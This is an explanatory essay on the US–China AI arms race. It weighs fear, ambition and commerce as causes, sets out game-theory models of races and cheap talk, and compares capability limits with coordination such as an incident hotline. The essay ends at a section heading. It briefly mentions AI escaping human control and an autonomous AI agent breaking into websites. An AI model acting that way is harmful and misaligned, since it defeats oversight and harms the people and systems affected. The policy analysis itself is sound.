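# Do beliefs about rivals drive the AI arms race, and should governance limit capability or coordinate conduct?

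## What is the AI arms race, and what is in dispute about it?

"AI arms race" is the common name for the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to military and economic use. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that a global arms race would follow if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Politicians have since applied the idea to much more than weapons. The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The prizes it lists, quoted by the law professors Arbel and Tokson in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), are the power to set global AI standards and broad economic and military benefits.

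People disagree about whether governments race because of what each believes its rival wants and can do, or for reasons that would hold whatever the rival did. They also disagree about what to do, particularly whether rules should cap how powerful AI systems may become or govern only how states behave.

### Arms races and security dilemmas

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power faster than usual, each in response to the other, much as diners in a loud restaurant raise their voices over one another until everyone is shouting and nobody hears any better. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace estimated, in Scharre's summary, that military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent in an arms race, and sometimes by 20 or 25. Wallace also required that the growth come from the rivalry and not from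 domestic politics, so the dispute over causes is partly about whether the term applies at all.

Britain and Germany ran a race of this kind with warships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran another with nuclear weapons. Only the first ended in a war between the rivals. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that arms races do not reliably cause war, and that much depends on whether the available weapons favour attack and whether the two sides are responding to each other or just modernising in parallel.

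A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other state responds in kind. Robert Jervis wrote the standard account of the idea in 1978. For example, after a burglary, a householder might put up a camera that also covers the neighbour's garden. Neither wants a quarrel, but the neighbour feels watched and puts up a camera and a high fence, and the householder then wonders what the neighbour has to hide.

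Another political scientist, Charles Glaser, pointed out that making a rival less safe is not a mistake in itself, since a frightened rival may be less inclined to attack. It becomes a mistake if the rival's response leaves the first state no better off, or worse off, than before. Some races involve no dilemma. If a state means to conquer its neighbour and the neighbour knows it, the two can arm against each other without either misunderstanding the other.

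### Beliefs about priorities and beliefs about progress

A government has to guess two things about a rival. Beliefs about priorities concern what the rival wants from AI and how much it will give up to get it. Beliefs about progress concern what the rival can already do with AI, or how soon it will be able to do more.

Suppose a café owner hears that the café across the road is hiring. She might conclude that its owner wants to put her out of business and will lose money for a year to do it, which is a belief about his priorities, or that he will have a second kitchen running by spring, which is a belief about his progress. She can check the kitchen by looking through the window. His intentions are harder to check, because he would deny wanting to ruin her whether or not he did.

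A competitor usually causes alarm only when people believe it is, to some degree, both hostile and capable. A hostile one with no prospect of catching up is a nuisance, and a capable one with friendly aims may be welcome. President Trump expressed both kinds of belief at the end of his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress", and reports that he put the American lead at a year or more. Xi called for joint work against the misuse of AI during the same visit, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Whether Americans see this as an offer to cooperate or as the trailing competitor asking the leader to slow down will depend on how much they trust Xi.

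Beijing has its own versions. It has accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI back, as NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported, which is a claim about American priorities. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA quoted that autumn, thinks that China remains close enough behind to believe that it can catch up, which is a belief about progress. (Public remarks are only evidence of what leaders believe. They also speak for voters, for companies and for effect on the other side.)

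### Why AI is harder to place than a weapon

AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity or the internal combustion engine, it changes many industries at once, and armies adopt it along with everyone else. Companies build most of it. Scharre cites an estimate that the US Defense Department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, some 0.7 percent of its budget, and notes that private firms accounted for the bulk of AI investment. The figures are old, but the mix of military and private investment persists. Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine both field drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But unlike a battleship, whose purpose is obvious, a data centre full of AI chips may serve hospitals, advertisers, weapons designers or all of them, and outsiders can't easily tell which. *The Nuclear Analogy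 in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that for this reason scholars tend not to call the whole competition an arms race, though they accept that it could contain one in military applications.

The prospect of much stronger systems raises the stakes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. Some writers think that the first state to have it could dominate all the others. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI, referring to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. If superintelligence would give a state that much power, even a modest chance that a rival will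 reach it first is frightening, and beliefs about progress matter a great deal.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is any such finish line, because know-how leaks. The American company OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson allow one exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owner's lead keeps growing, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down. This is a forecast, and a government that thinks such an AI is likely has much more reason to race.

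### The dispute over causes

One account holds that mutual fear creates the race. As Arbel and Tokson describe it, leaders announce that their country is in a race and invest heavily. The rival government takes the investment as a sign of aggressive intent and invests in turn, which seems to prove the leaders right. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who want to get there first are competing in a race China has not joined, and may give it a reason to join.

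Many people in Washington disagree, because they think the rivalry is real and the fear accurate. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, has said that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind militarily too. There is also evidence for this view. The two countries are at odds over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they would be even if nobody had invented AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the American lead is the best defence. The American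 company Anthropic says that three Chinese laboratories used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its models. This shows determined competition, but a company's desire for customers would explain it about as well as a state's desire for supremacy.

The third account is that commerce would drive development anyway. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that profit drives innovation, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of who is doing well. Even Arbel and Tokson, who blame race talk for a good deal, expect that without it normal competition would continue and "development would not stall". They think the difference would be in how much care companies take over testing and safeguards. Race talk is also useful to firms that want lighter regulation. A technology lobbyist has argued against separate state AI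 laws by saying they would slow America down against China, so in some cases commercial interest may be what prompts the talk of China.

These accounts can all be partly true, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) already treated them that way in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that race rhetoric carries its own dangers, but granted that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition for global leadership. The disagreement is over how much each account explains, and it comes down to whether Washington would hold back if it knew for certain that Beijing would. A government moved by fear would hold back. One that wants the upper hand would press on and use the opportunity to get ahead, and one whose companies are chasing sales might hardly react. Nobody can run this experiment, so all the evidence is indirect.

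### The dispute over remedies

A capability limit restricts how powerful AI systems, or the computing resources behind them, may become. It can be mutual, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when the leading naval powers agreed to cap their battleship fleets. An equivalent for AI might cap compute, the processing power that a developer may use to train a single model. The United States and China have no such agreement. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that both countries should want one, because a race to superintelligence carries so great a risk of war that restraint is in the interest of every state involved.

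A state can also limit its rival without the rival's agreement. American export controls on advanced chips work this way, and the Commerce Department extended them on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to rent chips that they could not buy. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if they know that the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule does not limit what American companies may build.

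A coordination agreement covers conduct, warning, information or timing, and does not itself cap what either side can build. One example is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a message would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is also a coordination agreement, because it restricts how a state uses a system without limiting what the system can do.

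The argument for mutual limits is that people could lose control of a very capable AI altogether, which Rendall and colleagues regard as the newest danger of a race. A hotline can report that accident but cannot prevent it. The argument for coordination is that rivals are more likely to agree to it. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship between Washington and Beijing can bear, and Trump, who believes he is ahead, has said he will not be "putting on brakes". Imposed limits are attractive because they do not need the other side's agreement, but they also give Beijing evidence for its belief that Washington means to keep China down.

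### How the first dispute bears on the second

If each government would prefer to hold back and arms only because it expects the other to arm, reassurance can stop the race. Warnings, shared information and visible restraint may be enough to change those expectations, while a chip embargo may confirm the rival's fears. Reassurance does little if each side would race whatever the other did. In that case, a government has to change the incentives to race, with limits it can check and enforce, or else try to stay ahead. Game theorists model the first case as an assurance game and the second as a prisoner's dilemma. Glaser, as Scharre reports, thinks that both cases occur, and that a state sometimes does well to compete even though its rival will arm in response, but sometimes would do better with restraint or arms control. If profit is the main cause of the race, a treaty will achieve little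 until each government can bind its own companies.

The answers to these two questions are only loosely linked, though. Frightened governments may still want hard limits, because a rival can promise restraint without meaning it. A hotline may appeal even to determined enemies, since neither gains from a war that starts by accident. Believing in a race can also affect governance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that see themselves as racing delay or weaken the agreements that might have calmed them, because each wants the lead.

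In late 2026 the United States and China were using some of every approach to AI except mutual limits. Washington issued its new chip rule on 16 November. Three days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military action should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ could find no details of them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures over the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

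## How can a belief about a rival start a race that neither side wants?

Two governments can both prefer a world without an AI race and still end up in one, because neither will hold back alone. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much trust the governments would need to avoid a race.

### Two games that look alike

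Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Points show how much a government likes each result. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2, because both have spent heavily, taken risks and finished about level. If only one races, it gets 3, because it is ahead but has paid for the lead and frightened its rival, while the government that held back gets 0.

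| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each government likes mutual restraint best, but it has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival holding back. Holding back gives it 4 points if the rival does the same and none if the rival races, for an expected value of 4p. Racing gives it 3 points if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, for an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only when 4p is more than 2 + p, which means p is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, for an expected 2.6 points against 2.4, although it doesn't want a race and thinks its rival will probably hold back.

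Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race. Each government does what it expects its rivals to do, so whichever outcome they all expect comes about.

If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every probability from 0 to 1. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint will race, because 5 is better than 4. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't help because neither government is racing out of fear.

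*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces the distinction to Thucydides and Hobbes, who listed gain and safety as separate reasons for fighting. In practice the two motives can be hard to tell apart. As the payoff for a lone lead rises from 3 towards 4, the confidence a government needs before it will hold back rises too, to 80 percent at 3.5 and about 95 percent at 3.9. Few governments are 95 percent sure that a rival will hold back, so a government that prefers mutual restraint may act exactly like one that doesn't. The required confidence also depends on the penalty for misplaced trust. If the payoff for holding back against a racer were 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the government could catch up quickly, 50 percent confidence would be enough when the payoff for a lone lead is 3.

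### Spirals and deterrence

Robert Jervis called a race driven by fear a spiral, which is now the usual term. He set out the spiral model in a 1976 book and returned to the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the spiral model as one in which the states seek only security. When a nervous government arms and its rival responds, the government knows that it meant no harm, so it sees no innocent explanation for the response and concludes that the rival was hostile all along.

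The deterrence model assumes a rival with real ambitions. Such a rival takes restraint as weakness, so the way to keep the peace is to ensure that it would lose more from aggression than it would gain. Both models had supporters in the United States during the Cold War, according to *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004). People who blamed misunderstanding wanted Washington to be friendly to the Soviet Union, and people who blamed weak deterrence wanted it to be tough.

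A government can lose by misjudging its rival in either direction. If it is tough on a nervous rival, it can turn mutual restraint into a race, which in the example cuts its payoff from 4 points to 2. If it trusts an ambitious rival, its payoff falls from 2 points to 0. Both mistakes lose 2 points in this example, so the government can't simply play safe by assuming the worst.

A government trying to work out whether its rival is frightened or ambitious learns almost nothing from the rival's build-up, because both kinds of state arm. Friendly speeches are not much better evidence. The rival's response to restraint is more informative. If the government slows one of its programmes and the rival slows something in return, that favours the spiral model, and if the rival hurries to take the lead, that favours deterrence. A cautious government can try this with something small that it can restart.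 The test can still mislead, because a nervous rival may suspect a trick and do nothing, and an ambitious one may play along while it waits for a bigger gain. In 1935 Germany accepted a naval accord that limited its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, and British leaders thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Hitler never meant to keep the agreement.

Another clue is what the rival builds. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Jervis thought the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A state that spends on bunkers and coastal guns worries its neighbours less than one that buys landing craft. Data centres have many uses, so they offer little evidence of this kind. A government might learn more from the timing of the rival's spending. If that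 spending rises and falls with the government's own, the rival is probably reacting to the government, though both may be reacting to the same scientific breakthrough.

A rival that previously had an advantage and didn't press it has also given some evidence of modest aims. None of these signs is conclusive, and a government that needs two-thirds confidence may not reach it.

### How a few committed racers can make everyone race

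Jervis thought spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. Baliga and Sjöström show that leaders could understand them perfectly and still race. In their game, each government almost certainly prefers that nobody arm, and both know this, but the small remaining doubt can make an arms race certain.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Building has a cost, c, which may be money or anything else the leader would have to give up, and each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. A government that stays unarmed while its rival builds suffers a loss, d, which is larger than any possible cost. So a government that is sure its rival will build also builds. Being the only one armed brings a small advantage. For a few possible governments, called committed racers, this advantage is worth more than the cost of building, so they build whatever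 the rival does.

A government whose cost of building is just too high for it to be a committed racer would hold back if it were sure that its rival would. But the rival might be a committed racer, and because this government's cost is still low, even a slight chance of that is reason enough to build. A government with a slightly higher cost can foresee this, so it worries about both committed and nearly committed racers, and it builds too. The same reasoning then leads governments with still higher costs to build. Depositors behave the same way in a bank run, when people who don't need their money withdraw it because others might.

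Whether the reasoning stops depends on how common governments with each cost are. Let F(c) be the probability that the rival's cost is below c. A government with cost c that expects every rival with a lower cost to build faces an average loss of F(c) × d if it holds back. If that loss is at least c for every possible cost, all governments build, however rare the committed racers are. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and d is 1.2. A government with a cost of 0.5 expects half of its possible rivals to build, so holding back would bring an average loss of 0.6. That is more than its cost, so it builds, and the same is true at every other cost. But if only one possible rival in ten had a cost below 0.5, the average loss would be 0.12 and the government would hold back.

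Another invented example, which is not Baliga and Sjöström's model, makes the collapse easier to follow. In it, a government's rival could be any of many types. Each type has a confidence threshold, which is how likely it must think the other side is to hold back before it will do so itself. In the first example the threshold was two-thirds. Here the thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.1. The types with thresholds above 1, about 11 percent of the total, never hold back, because no probability is higher than 1.

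If everyone starts out certain that others will show restraint, the 11 percent still race, so the true chance of restraint is 89 percent. Types that need a chance above 89 percent to hold back then race too, which lowers the chance to 77 percent. As this repeats, expected restraint falls from 100 percent to 89, 77, 63, 48, 31, 12 and finally 0. These rounds are steps in the leaders' reasoning, so they can all happen before anyone has built anything.

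Making the committed racers rarer doesn't help much. If they were 1 percent of the types and the other thresholds were still spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, expected restraint would still reach zero, after sixteen rounds instead of seven. Removing the wary types in the middle does help. If 11 percent still never hold back but everyone else's threshold is between 0.2 and 0.6, 89 percent confidence is more than enough for all the others, and they hold back.

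Committed racers may arm for reasons other than aggression. Baliga and Sjöström mention the prestige of leading a nuclear state and the wish to please an important constituency with new weapons. A government that would race for profit or votes can therefore frighten a rival into racing, even if the rival would have preferred to hold back. This makes it harder to treat fear, commerce and domestic politics as competing explanations, because a little of one may trigger another.

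The collapse also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knew one government's costs and only the other's were secret, mutual restraint would usually be possible again, provided that committed racers were rare. So a government that could make its motives clear might benefit somewhat even if its rival stayed secretive. That would be difficult, because a government with bad motives would want to look just as frank.

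### When cheap talk prevents a race

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and binds nobody. Baliga and Sjöström count arms treaties as cheap talk too, because no world court can enforce them. Such talk seems unlikely to help, because peaceful and aggressive governments both want their rivals to hold back and so have the same reason to claim to be peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar argument in 1990. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the most natural code, in which peaceful governments say "dove" and tougher ones say "hawk", fails in their game. The tougher governments would want to say "dove" as well, and the race would go ahead with certainty.

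A less natural code does work. It divides governments into three groups. A few are very tough, and these include the committed racers. A few are fairly tough, and lean towards arming but would hold back if they were sure the rival would too. The large majority are normal. Normal and very tough governments say "dove", and fairly tough governments say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the normal ones hold back and the very tough ones build.

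No government gains by switching messages. A normal government that said "hawk" would get into more races. A very tough one wants its rival unarmed, and saying "dove" gives it the best chance of that. A fairly tough government most wants to avoid guessing wrong, and if it says "hawk", it will know what the rival is going to do.

The code works because it takes the wary governments out of the group that says "dove". In the illustration with thresholds, suppose that every government with a threshold between 0.6 and 1 says "hawk". Committed racers then make up a fifth of those that say "dove". The others in that group can be 80 percent confident that a rival who also says "dove" will hold back, and they need at most 60 percent. In Baliga and Sjöström's own game, talk can cut the probability of a race from 1 to almost 0 if committed racers are rare enough.

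But such talk occasionally leads a normal government to trust a very tough one and end up unarmed against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no form of cheap talk can avoid this without making the race certain again, because a committed racer will never admit to being one. Talk may also fail to prevent a race, since the same game has one outcome in which both sides ignore messages and another in which talk prevents a race only about half the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference because both sides would race even if they believed each other.

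The result shows that cheap talk can work between rational rivals who distrust each other, but it is much weaker evidence that cheap talk works in practice. Both governments have to share a code in which two tough talkers make peace, and no foreign ministry teaches such a code. Baliga and Sjöström offer Ronald Reagan as an example of a hawk in their sense, because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. But many things changed in between, including the Soviet leadership. The political scientist Robert Trager also finds, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), that costless statements by an adversary can change what a state believes about its intentions. In his model, a state that feels threatened can give in, stand firm, arm, look for new allies or strike first, so an adversary has reason to consider these responses before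 making threats.

A costly signal is more persuasive because a state with hostile aims would find it too expensive to imitate, but a high cost alone isn't enough. If both sides in the first example will race and get 2 unless a gesture persuades the rival to hold back, a government that wants mutual restraint would gain 2 points from the gesture, by moving from 2 to 4. An ambitious government, which gets 5 for a lone lead, would gain 3. If the gesture costs both the same, as a lavish summit would, the ambitious government would be willing to pay more for it than the government that wants restraint.

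A good signal must hurt the ambitious government more than the honest one, for instance because it requires giving up equipment that only a racer would need. If sending the signal takes 1 point from the honest government and 4 from the ambitious one, the honest government sends it because it ends up with 3 points instead of 2. The ambitious government refuses because it would end up with 1 instead of 2. In a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, which Baliga and Sjöström discuss, what a state builds early on gives its rival information about whether it is greedy or only wants security.

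### What happens when rivals learn about each other's progress?

Beliefs about progress affect a race differently from beliefs about motives. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examine how much care competitors will take when each wants to build the first powerful AI. They conclude that the competitors may be safest when they know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own.

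In the model, each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of care between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the care the winner took. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

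The larger the maximum, μ, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Complete care sets a team back by at most one point. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions seldom changes who wins, but if μ is 0.5, a weak, reckless team can easily beat a strong, careful one.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, n teams that all take the same care, s, each win with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its care by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds the same tiny amount to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n), so each team takes that much care, up to the maximum of 1.

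If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care than weak ones, because they can afford to. If all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap between the two best teams. The leader's care is the size of that gap divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1, because a leader with a rival close behind can't afford to be slow. Putting some numbers into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

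| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it has less reason to take the risk. More enmity increases the danger, and in these examples so do more teams. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge with two bitter enemies and a maximum of 2, but safer with milder enmity and a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this, although they state without qualification in their conclusion that more information increases the risk.

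Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing nothing, even about themselves, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies now test their own models constantly, so whether what they learn is private or public matters more today.

The model also assumes that a team with any lead, however small, is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace this rule with a contest between two states that depends partly on luck. The probability that a state wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where its lead is its score minus its rival's and m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, their model becomes that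 of Armstrong and colleagues.

Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners a little then greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is riskier when decisiveness, m, is above 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public, some states discover that they are far apart, and both can be careful because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. Others discover that they are nearly level, and both cut corners. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the added caution between distant rivals outweighs the added risk between close ones.

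Learning a rival's position tends to raise the risk when the two are close in the race, dislike each other intensely and believe that a small lead will decide the outcome. It tends to lower the risk when they are far apart or when the outcome depends mainly on luck. A state that knows only its own weak position may keep taking chances because it doesn't know that it has already lost the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for something that works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say what an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the project rose sharply. By this reasoning, an AI race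 would be fairly decisive if each new model is a larger version of the last, but not if progress depends on finding an unknown new method.

They also match their results to four historical cases. Their example of close rivals with public knowledge is the satellite race. President Eisenhower knew of the Soviet programme but underestimated it and gave speed a low priority. When the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Soviet progress public, he made the American programme a top priority again, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. Their example of close rivals with private knowledge is South Africa, which assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race with its enemies. For a large public gap they use Argentina and Brazil, which could have built nuclear weapons but were openly far behind the nuclear powers. For a large private gap they use the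 missile race of the late 1950s, in which the United States wrongly believed it was far behind.

The cases make the ideas easier to picture, but they are poor tests of the model. There is only one for each combination, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them knowing how they had turned out. The cases also fit the model only loosely. In the model, the danger comes from carelessness in developing the technology, but building a thousand missiles is not the same as skipping safety checks on one, and a failed satellite launch harms nobody in other countries.

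The benefits of a large gap also depend on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, finds that when the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, because a laggard facing certain defeat may prefer a dangerous gamble.

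Two other models together suggest that secrecy may calm rivals who have no agreement but undermine an agreement that already exists. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that refuses arms inspections and leaves a larger one guessing whether it has weapons of mass destruction. The doubt partly substitutes for real weapons, so the small country has less reason to build them, though it may still be attacked. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers AI companies that have agreed to slow down. The longer a company can keep new capabilities hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

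In both the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, every team is already racing. A team can be so careful that it will probably lose, but it can't propose that nobody build the technology. The models can therefore show how beliefs about progress make a race more or less dangerous, but not whether such beliefs would start one.

### A formula in which trust makes no difference

Some models leave no room for beliefs about the rival at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper mainly about how hard it is for people to check the work of AI systems, include a short treatment of competition between states. In it, each state values its own capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's. With ρ for the coefficient, this is:

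value = own capability − ρ × rival's capability

If ρ is 0, the state doesn't care what its rival has. If ρ is 1, it cares only about the difference between them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ρ is 0.9 and that a step forward adds 1 unit of capability at a cost of 0.3. A state that takes the step alone gains 0.7, and its rival loses 0.9. If both take it, each loses 0.2. Yet each state does better by taking the step whatever the other does, since gaining 0.7 is better than gaining nothing and losing 0.2 is better than losing 0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Catalini and colleagues assume that the race is one.

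The rivalry coefficient, ρ, doesn't affect whether a state races. A state's restraint doesn't reduce its rival's capability, so the second half of the formula is the same whether the state races or not. A higher ρ makes the shared result worse but gives neither state more reason to race. (In the Armstrong model, enmity does change behaviour, because a team that cuts corners may take the victory from its rival.) The formula also assumes that more capability is always better for the state that has it, and omits the danger a powerful system might pose to its owner. Anyone who doubts those assumptions has no reason to accept that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

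### Which game are governments playing?

Katzke and Futerman do doubt them, because of the dangers they see in a race to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) credits them and Young with moving the discussion from the prisoner's dilemma to a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. In the first example, the disagreement is over whether a lone lead is worth 3 or 5. A value of 3 looks reasonable if the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, but even 5 may be too low if the winner could safely dominate everyone else.

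Game theory can't supply that number. The number depends on what advanced AI will be like, which nobody knows, and on what each government wants, which outsiders can only infer. A government could even move from one game to the other because it changed its mind about AI, not about its rival. For example, a president who came to believe that superintelligence would probably escape human control would have less reason to want it first.

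The two governments may also want different things, with one preferring mutual restraint and the other seeking an advantage. If the first government recognises this, it will race too, and to an outside observer the race will look the same as one between two frightened states or two ambitious ones.

A government is also not a single player with one set of preferences, as Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge at the end of *Arms Races and Negotiations*. They note that extremists in both countries may dislike talks that reduce tension and try to wreck them. A defence ministry might want its country to be the only one ahead, while the finance ministry would gladly stop paying for the race. The country's choice would then depend on which ministry had more influence over the leader at the time.

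Spending records don't show a country's motives either. Statistical work on arms races, beginning with Lewis Fry Richardson's equations, can show that one country's spending rises after its rival's. But a country that matches its rival's every increase may fear falling behind, or it may have wanted to dominate from the start and be spending whatever that takes.

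## How do leaders' statements make AI a security priority?

The governments in these models already think that a rival's AI could hurt them. In practice, somebody has to persuade them, often in public, through speeches, hearings and newspaper advertisements. Political scientists call this process securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*, arguing that an issue becomes a security matter when people come to treat it as one, whether or not the danger is real. Researchers can therefore study how AI became a security matter without first settling how dangerous Chinese AI is.

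### From a warning to an emergency

Suppose the mayor of a riverside town says the next flood will wash the town away unless the council suspends its planning rules and builds a wall at once. She is the speaker, the flood is the claimed threat to survival, the council is the audience, and suspending the rules is the exceptional measure.

Her attempt could fail at any of these steps. If the warning came from the owner of the cement works instead, the councillors might thank him and do nothing. If the river threatened only a few cellars, they would leave it to the drainage committee as a routine problem. They might hear a frightening case from a speaker they respect and still vote no. Or they might agree that the river could destroy the town, but build the wall under the usual rules and out of the usual budget.

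Buzan and colleagues counted an issue as a security priority if the audience accepted the threat enough for a leader to justify an exceptional measure, even if the audience didn't adopt the measure. This test is easy to meet, because a researcher can nearly always find somebody who accepted the threat. To show that a statement affected policy, a researcher needs to find a decision that changed and some sign that it would have gone differently without the statement.

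Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies securitisation theory to AI companies. She points to a newspaper article in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used "we" for both himself and the United States, so that a threat to one sounded like a threat to the other. In their review of academic and policy writing on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks concluded that securitisation largely drives that framing. Officials and commentators treat AI as decisive for national security because it has both military and civilian uses.

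Exceptional measures usually give a state new powers, but with AI the measure is often a decision not to use ordinary ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. People who hold this belief accept some risk to privacy and security now in return for a lead that would let their country write the rules later.

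### Putin and the "ruler of the world"

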